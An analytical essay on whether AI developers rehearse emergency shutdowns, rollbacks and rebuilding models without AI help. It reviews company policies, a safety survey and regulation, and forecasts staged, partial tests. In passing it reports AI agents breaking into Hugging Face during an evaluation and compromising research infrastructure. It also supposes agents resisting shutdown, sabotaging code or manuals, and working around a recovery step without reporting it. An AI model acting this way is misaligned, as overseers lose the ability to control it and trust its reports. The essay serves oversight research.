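In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which no longer includes the commitment on readiness. It has seven governance commitments, on subjects such as reporting violations and protecting employees who raise concerns. The change log describes the new version as "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to a separate explanation. OpenAI was more open in its own log, where it listed the change to its drills and gave a reason.

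None of this shows that Anthropic has stopped running exercises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, says it isn't meant to cover every obligation and that the company deals with additional legal requirements in separate documents. One of those may well cover emergencies. But outsiders can no longer point to a promise in the policy and ask whether the company has kept it.

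Like OpenAI, Anthropic has kept the emergency measure but dropped the promise to practise it. Version 3.4 still commits Anthropic to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model and lacks a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks. Pausing a training run on thousands of expensive chips is probably harder than it sounds, and an exercise would show who could order the pause and how long it would take.

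The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that describes its safeguards and discusses how effective they are. This report would be a good place to disclose such an exercise. If staff had practised cutting off access to a model and needed four hours, that figure would belong in it.

### What five companies told a survey

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on safety. For the summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, it collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June, a month before the Hugging Face break-in. Five of them returned its questionnaire, and xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral did not.

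One question was about emergency response. Companies could tick any of five measures:

- a tested ability to return to an earlier version of a model worldwide within 12 hours
- a tested ability to tighten a model's safeguards or restrict what it can do
- at least one "full live emergency response drill/simulation" in the past 12 months
- a written emergency plan, with a named commander and staff on duty around the clock
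- 24-hour contacts with the relevant government agencies

| Company | Answer |
|---|---|
| Z.ai | Ticked all five, including the live drill |
| OpenAI | Chose "other", described its plans and cited a real rollback |
| Anthropic | Chose "other" and referred to its policies and transparency page |
| Google DeepMind | Returned the survey but left this answer blank |
| Meta | Returned the survey but left this answer blank |

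Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported a full live drill. It had selected the same options a year earlier, according to the Future of Life Institute. In its answer, Z.ai didn't say what the drill involved, how long the response took or what went wrong. The option's wording is also ambiguous, because "full live" suggests a demanding test but "simulation" could describe something much easier. Z.ai also told the institute that it had not published an official safety framework, so outsiders can't compare its answer with one.

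The institute's summary nevertheless credits Z.ai with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure", presumably at least partly because of these answers. That may be fair. It also shows how easily a ticked box can become a favourable judgement when nobody outside the company has seen the drill. (The credit didn't help much overall, since Z.ai's grade was D−.)

OpenAI's rollback is better evidence than a ticked survey option, because it was a real event and not a staged one. In April 2025 the company released an update that made its model GPT-4o excessively flattering, and then withdrew it. This showed that engineers could replace a model that the public was using. But the conditions were fairly easy, because the engineers had a known earlier version to go back to and the model did nothing to prevent its replacement. The survey option also required the test to include models in use inside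 the company, and OpenAI didn't state in its answer whether the rollback included them.

The evidence is also getting old. In the 2025 survey, OpenAI wrote that it had used the rollback mechanism "within the last year". In 2026 it described the same event in nearly the same words, but changed this phrase to "last year". By then the rollback had happened more than 12 months earlier, too long ago to count under the institute's option. OpenAI may have tested the mechanism since, but it doesn't mention a later test in its answer.

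In its answer, Anthropic cited its Responsible Scaling Policy, from which it had removed a commitment to exercises three months before the institute stopped collecting evidence. It also cited a separate compliance framework, which may contain more about exercises.

All of these accounts come from the companies themselves. The companies knew that the institute would publish their answers and that experts would use them to assign grades, so they had a reason to sound prepared. But a company's lawyers may not want it to confirm anything about its emergency plans, and the institute let companies skip any question that was difficult or inconvenient to answer. Google DeepMind's blank cell could therefore mean that it held no drill, or that it held an excellent one and kept it private.

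The lack of a tick is still weak evidence that a company hasn't held a proper drill. Suppose 60% of companies that had held one would tick the box, as would 20% of those that hadn't, perhaps because they had run a tabletop exercise. If a company was equally likely to have held a proper drill or not, a tick would raise the probability that it had to 75%, and the lack of one would lower it to about 33%. These percentages are invented, but with any plausible ones the survey can't settle whether a particular company held a drill.

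In another survey answer, OpenAI told the institute that an AI monitor covered "all standard internal coding agent deployments". Weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. If that evaluation didn't count as a "standard" deployment, the answer could have been true even if the agents that broke in were unmonitored. Cloudflare's early tests of its largest data centre had a similar gap.

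Real orders to withdraw a model could eventually provide better evidence than surveys. The Future of Life Institute reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic's model Fable 5 suspended within days of its public release in June 2026, citing national security. A published timeline of how Anthropic carried out the order, including how long it took to cut off the last customer, would be such evidence. But it would only cover a cooperative shutdown of a product, which is easier than stopping agents that are trying to avoid shutdown.

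### Legal duties to plan and report

The law requires banks and stock exchanges to test their recovery, whereas the main rules for AI developers mostly require them to publish plans and report incidents.

| Rules | What they require for emergencies | Is a drill among these duties? |
|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | A published safety framework, and incident reports within 15 days | No |
| New York: RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | No |
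| European Union: Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Tracking of serious incidents, and first reports within 2 to 15 days | No |

The details of the American laws come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the European code, a developer that reports a serious incident must send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must keep the records for at least five years. A company could meet all these duties even if it handled the emergency badly.

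The laws resemble the companies' own policies because they drew on them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that such voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for both American laws and the EU's AI Act. If the leading frameworks had contained detailed promises about drills, lawmakers might have copied those too.

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and to follow that framework. A company that promises a yearly drill in its framework could therefore break the law by skipping one, while a company that promises only to "maintain response procedures" can comply without ever rehearsing them. This could make companies more likely to hold the drills they promise, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to remove the promise. There is no evidence that this is why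 Anthropic's wording changed.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template based mainly on the European code and partly on SB 53. It includes a section on readiness for serious incidents, so a company that followed it would have to write at least something on the subject. METR cautions that the template isn't a recommendation and may not fully comply with either set of rules.

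A regulator could improve on this without dictating how companies handle emergencies. It could require one unannounced test a year in which staff have to stop a running group of agents, and ask companies to report how long it took and what the test left out. That would be a much lighter burden than India's rules for stock exchanges.

### Restoring service and rebuilding without AI

The best public evidence of recovery drills at AI developers comes from Google and Meta, which ran disaster tests long before they sold access to large AI models. Those tests give some reason to think that both companies could restore their AI products after an ordinary failure, since the products depend on the same kinds of machines and networks. But the published accounts mainly cover general infrastructure and older services. They don't show how long it would take to restart an interrupted training run, or whether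 the staff restarting it would need help from an AI that was also down.

The survey didn't cover this. Returning to an earlier version of a model is a different task from restoring service, because it requires working computers and access to the earlier version. OpenAI had both when it rolled back GPT-4o. A company could roll back a model in an hour and still take a week to recover from the loss of a data centre.

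None of the drill commitments, survey answers or emergency measures described here includes a reconstitution test, which would check whether staff could rebuild a model, or the software that trains it, without AI help. The Future of Life Institute's survey had no option for reporting one, so the companies' silence is even weaker evidence that they don't run such tests than their blank answers are that they don't run live drills.

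A company might have run such a test privately and would have a motive to keep a bad result quiet, because it would show customers and competitors how much the company depends on its own models. The institute could find out a little more by adding one question to its next survey: "In the past 12 months, have your staff rebuilt and run any part of your training software without AI tools, and what did the test leave out?"

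Drills for stopping AI could also incidentally produce some evidence of how much a company's work depends on it. If OpenAI's staff paused every internal agent after an alert and kept them off for a week, the company would learn which work continued, slowed down or stopped. A half-hour pause would show almost none of this, because most people can wait that long for a tool to come back.

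## Whether reconstitution tests at AI developers will become staged and partial

No AI developer has publicly described a reconstitution test, so the prediction that such tests will be staged and partial is an inference from how other organisations rehearse recovery and what AI companies have disclosed about their work. It applies only to companies that run a test, and most AI developers probably won't run one in the next few years.

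The argument has four premises:

1. A realistic test takes engineers and computers away from a race with competitors.
2. AI help is the hardest dependency to remove, and also the most expensive.
3. The developer runs the test and gains from a pass.
4. No outside rule fixes what the test must include.

If all four hold, managers have reasons to make the test easier and nobody outside can stop them. This can happen without dishonesty, as it did when Larkfield's engineer staged the seed company's drill mostly by being careful.

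### Engineers and computers in a race

AI companies quickly find a use for any spare computing power. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted its model Astra to more secure research environments because of early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), says that over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through scored attempts, fell by 59%. Researchers' use of other models rose enough to make up about 85% of the drop. A team that wanted chips for a rebuild would have to take them from colleagues who had plans for them.

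Staff time looks like a smaller obstacle. If 50 of a company's 2,000 employees spent four weeks on a rebuild, they would use about 0.2% of its total staff time for the year. However, the people who know the training systems best are also the hardest to spare.

OpenAI has already given up more resources than a reconstitution test would take. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power in its Astra-class experiments went to testing safety and security improvements. A company trying to keep up with its rivals can evidently spare the resources after an alarming incident, but in an ordinary month a test would have to compete with other work for them.

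Some leaders of these companies also say they want to go slower. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Competition therefore seems more likely to limit the size of tests than to prevent them.

### Working without AI

Until June 2026, OpenAI's research staff worked more total hours than their AI agents ran. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher was then using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) put the figure at $2,400 in November.

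How much a rebuild would slow down without agents depends on how much work an agent does in a day compared with a person. Suppose a team with agents could rebuild a training system in four weeks. If each agent does a tenth of a person's work, the same team would need a little over five weeks without them. If each does as much as a person, the team would need about sixteen. Both estimates assume the staff can do the agents' share of the work at all.

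OpenAI's account of its help sessions gives some reason to doubt that its engineers could manage without AI agents. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance has declined, and one team has stopped holding the sessions. There are also fewer posts in one of the main internal technical support channels. OpenAI links these declines to agents, which its staff say are very good at this kind of troubleshooting. The sessions also spread knowledge among staff, and engineers would need that knowledge if the agents were gone.

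METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic to estimate how much AI speeds up the work there (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase.

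If the earlier pace was 1 and the current pace is 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase. Taking AI away from everyone would reduce the pace to about 1.2, a loss of 40%. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that extra computing power for experiments accounts for much of the increase. If so, AI's share would be below half, and the loss below 25%. A test that took AI away from one team would reduce the company's pace by far less than either figure.

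Other evidence suggests that people could still manage. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Despite these large increases, the agents still needed help with or failed at most of the tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that humans are "still central to AI development". METR likewise found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own.

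Anthropic's figures are also less alarming when combined. Claude writes just over 80% of the company's merged code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. If both figures cover the same code and the second is per engineer, the roughly 20% that Claude doesn't write is about 1.6 times what an engineer shipped per quarter in 2024. On that reading, engineers as a group still write code, although some individuals have stopped.

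So a company that ran an AI-free rebuild today might well pass, and would have less reason to stage it than it may have in two years. Because the agents are much better at some work than others, a company could also easily choose a task that its staff can still do without them. The agents succeeded at 79% of OpenAI's tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of those in writing the code that serves models to users. Engineers presumably still do much of the serving work themselves, so a test of rebuilding some of it without AI would be easy to pass. Overseeing a long training run without AI would probably be harder.

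### Marking their own work

Anthropic has already had to judge itself on a close result, and it let METR check the judgement. The company's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic publicly put the speed-up from AI at less than double, but was less certain in a private version of the same report. There Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and wrote that a factor above two "seems plausible". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

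METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR (2026) had concluded in May that Anthropic's February report on the same subject did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

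These were risk assessments rather than recovery tests, but a company deciding whether its engineers had rebuilt something "without AI" would face similar judgement calls. Anthropic may also be better at this than its competitors. Its rounding down came to light because it showed an outsider the private figures, and outsiders could not detect the same practice at a company that kept its figures private.

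Outside observers are the obvious remedy. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations in the company. They would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and would verify safety practices and report incidents. If evaluators like these watched a reconstitution test, the third premise would be much weaker, at least at Anthropic.

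The METR assessment shows the limits of evaluation by invitation. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Evaluators who depend on being invited back are more independent than employees but less independent than inspectors with a legal right to enter.

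Anthropic's reason for the redactions, that the information could speed up other developers, would apply even more strongly to a reconstitution test. An accurate log of how engineers rebuilt a frontier training system would be close to instructions for building one. Companies would therefore have a legitimate reason to publish the result but withhold the log, and outsiders might be unable to tell whether the test had been hard or easy.

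A developer might not gain from passing a reconstitution test. A pass would reassure a regulator, but it would also show that skilled engineers can do without the product the company sells. The company could tell the regulator that its staff can manage without AI while telling customers that nobody can, but it would be easier to avoid the subject.

### Rules and pledges

None of the main rules for AI developers in California, New York or the European Union requires even an ordinary emergency drill, so the fourth premise is currently true. The rules rely heavily on the companies' own safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Seven scored zero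 for involving internal auditors.

Low scores are unsurprising in a young industry, and Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do. Their more relevant finding is that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions. A company that promised to test recovery without AI "as appropriate" could take every shortcut that Larkfield took without breaking its promise.

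A company could bind itself with a precise promise, but the recent record of voluntary promises is poor. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that its panel includes prominent advocates. The panel's grades may be harsh for that reason. But Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had been weakened without a clear justification, and anyone can compare the old and new wording. For instance, OpenAI's change to its yearly safety drills is in its change log.

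Weaker promises don't always lead to weaker behaviour. OpenAI paused some of its training only weeks after the institute criticised it, but it did so after an incident, and a promise to test matters most when no incident has occurred.

The dependence on competitors could easily spread to reconstitution tests. If a company would lose a month by testing alone, it can say that it will test when the others do. A rule that applied to all of them would largely solve this, since no company would fall behind the others.

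### How a hard test gets easier

A company's first reconstitution test may well be its best, because enthusiasts will have pushed for it. The prediction that tests will become staged and partial is about later tests. The table illustrates this with a developer that makes one reasonable exception each year. It gives invented chances that a company unable to rebuild without AI would pass anyway, and assumes that 95% of companies that can rebuild pass every time.

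| Year | New exception | Unable companies that pass | Justified confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | Staff may read manuals that AI has written. | 25% | 79% |
| 3 | Managers choose the team, to protect a product launch. | 45% | 68% |
| 4 | The team rebuilds an older system that is cheaper to run. | 70% | 58% |

Each row starts from 50%. Someone could defend every exception, and a board that saw only four passes in a row would have no reason to notice the change.

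A test can also become easier without any new exceptions. Suppose the company always lets the team keep one AI tool that monitors training runs for errors. As that tool takes over more of the work, the test covers less of what staff would have to do without it.

Some organisations' drills have become less severe over time, while others' have become harder. Netflix began with sudden failures of whole zones, found them too disruptive and switched to moving traffic in stages. Google's tests became harder over the years, with strong support from a vice president, and India's rules for stock exchanges became stricter after a humiliating outage. These are only a few well-documented cases, but they suggest that drills stay hard when somebody powerful wants them to be. Whether an AI developer's tests become staged and partial may therefore depend on whether it has such a person.

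### Five forecasts

These forecasts cover the first few reconstitution tests that large AI developers describe publicly by the end of 2028, if they describe any. Each percentage is a rough judgement of how likely the forecast is to hold for most of those tests.

| Forecast | Chance | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff discuss a rebuild instead of doing one. | 60% | Engineers start with empty machines and finish with a trained model that somebody evaluates. |
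| When staff do rebuild something, they use a small, old model in place of the current one. | 75% | They use the training software that the company relies on that month, even if the model is small. |
| AI-written documentation and tools stay available. | 85% | The company lists what it took away and describes what went wrong without it. |
| Managers pick the best engineers. | 80% | A lottery picks the team, and it includes people who joined after agents took over most of the coding. |
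| The company announces the date in advance. | 90% | Staff learn of the test on the day it starts. |

A discussion is the easiest test to run, and the comprehension audit that Bodkin and colleagues proposed is a respectable form of one. Asking engineers to explain their training system without AI would be useful. It would be misleading only if the company reported the answers as proof that the engineers could build another system.

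A reconstitution test can reasonably use a small model, since nobody could afford to repeat a full-size training run for practice. Using old software is a bigger problem, because engineers wrote most of it by hand a few years ago and many still remember how it works. Rebuilding it would show that they have kept an old skill, but not that they understand the code agents have written since.

Whether staff may fairly use AI-written documentation in a test depends on the emergency being simulated. If a company had only lost access to its AI, staff could still read the manuals the AI had already written. If the company had switched the AI off because it suspected sabotage, staff could not trust the manuals or much of the code. OpenAI discovered in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, so the second case is plausible. A test that leaves everything available covers only the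 milder emergency, and a summary for the board may omit which emergency was tested.

Testing the best engineers, as forecast, can also be fair or misleading depending on what the company claims. A company that claims only to keep a small team capable of a rebuild can fairly test that team. The test is misleading if the company concludes from the result that its staff in general have kept the skill.

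Advance notice could undermine even a test that takes weeks. Nobody can learn to build a training system over a weekend, but the AI would remain available until the test began. Staff with two months' warning could ask agents to write step-by-step instructions for the exact task, then follow them while nominally working without AI.

Secrecy makes all five forecasts hard to check. Companies may describe only their best tests, so the published ones may not be representative. A demanding test at one company would be evidence against the forecasts for that company, but little evidence about companies that published nothing.

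### Why the forecasts could be wrong

The large developers employ some of the world's best reliability engineers, and a few already have tools that could expose a dependence on AI. Meta's BellJar blocks every outside system that a team hasn't listed. If a recovery program now called an AI model, it would fail in BellJar until somebody listed the model. This would catch hidden dependencies in software, but it would reveal less about people's dependence on AI, because BellJar runs a procedure that somebody has already written and doesn't show whether anyone could repair it without AI.

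Incidents also create pressure for better tests. Cloudflare tested the loss of its largest data centre only after losing it. But companies may prepare only for the kind of incident they have just had. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI tightened its research environments and extended its monitoring. These were sensible changes, but they don't test whether people could rebuild anything. Lawsuits create similarly narrow pressure. The Future of Life Institute reports a growing number of wrongful-death cases against AI companies. These cases concern what chatbots told vulnerable people, so they give companies a reason to change their products but hardly any reason to rehearse a rebuild.

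A serious incident that forced a company to work without its AI for weeks would provide the evidence that a test is supposed to provide, and managers would find it much harder to ignore than a forecast.

AI also makes ordinary restoration tests much cheaper. Suppose Larkfield's agent rebuilds all four programs on rented machines every night for a year without a failure. By the rule of three, the company could be fairly sure that the agent fails less than 1% of the time. Most companies have far weaker evidence about their backups, and these tests would have caught Larkfield's unreadable one. But the directors should be hardly more confident that their staff could rebuild the shop without the agent. The company might even be worse off if the agent works around an outdated step in the recovery plan every night without reporting it, and nobody corrects the step.

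If developers report hundreds of successful restorations by agents, people could easily take them as evidence about reconstitution too. This mistake may be a more likely source of false assurance than a staged test, because it can happen without any reconstitution test.

### Where data centres are a poor guide

Most of the evidence behind the forecasts comes from drills that restore machines and data, but people's understanding can't be restored in the same way. When Larkfield's engineer loads a backup, the database is the same as before, but there is no backup of what an engineer understood in 2024. Even if a company stores every document that engineer wrote, somebody still has to read them and relearn the system by trial and error. Relearning a forgotten skill may take months however much the company spends, whereas faster disks would have shortened GitLab's 18-hour restoration.

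The loss is also gradual. Engineers may not notice that they are losing the ability to debug their own training code while an agent does it for them, whereas everyone in a building notices a power cut within minutes. Nobody has measured how fast experienced developers lose this skill, so there is no equivalent of the failure rates that engineers use for valves.

A pass is also harder to define for a rebuilt AI model. Larkfield can place an order and see whether a packing slip comes out. A rebuilt model would behave differently from the original even if everything had gone well, and people could disagree about whether it was good enough, which leaves more room for a generous verdict than in most data-centre drills.

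Total loss of AI may also be less likely than a power failure, which data centres have fairly often. No developer is known to have lost access to all AI at once. When OpenAI restricted Astra, its researchers moved much of their work to other models. If a complete loss is very unlikely, skipping an expensive test could be reasonable, especially for a small company.

The comparison with backups may also understate the value of staged tests. Rebuilding a system without AI improves the skills of the people who do it, whereas restoring a backup doesn't improve the backup. If the same twenty engineers rebuilt an old model every spring, on a date they had known for months, the result would be weak evidence about whether the rest of the company could do it, but those engineers would have recent practice at building a model without AI.
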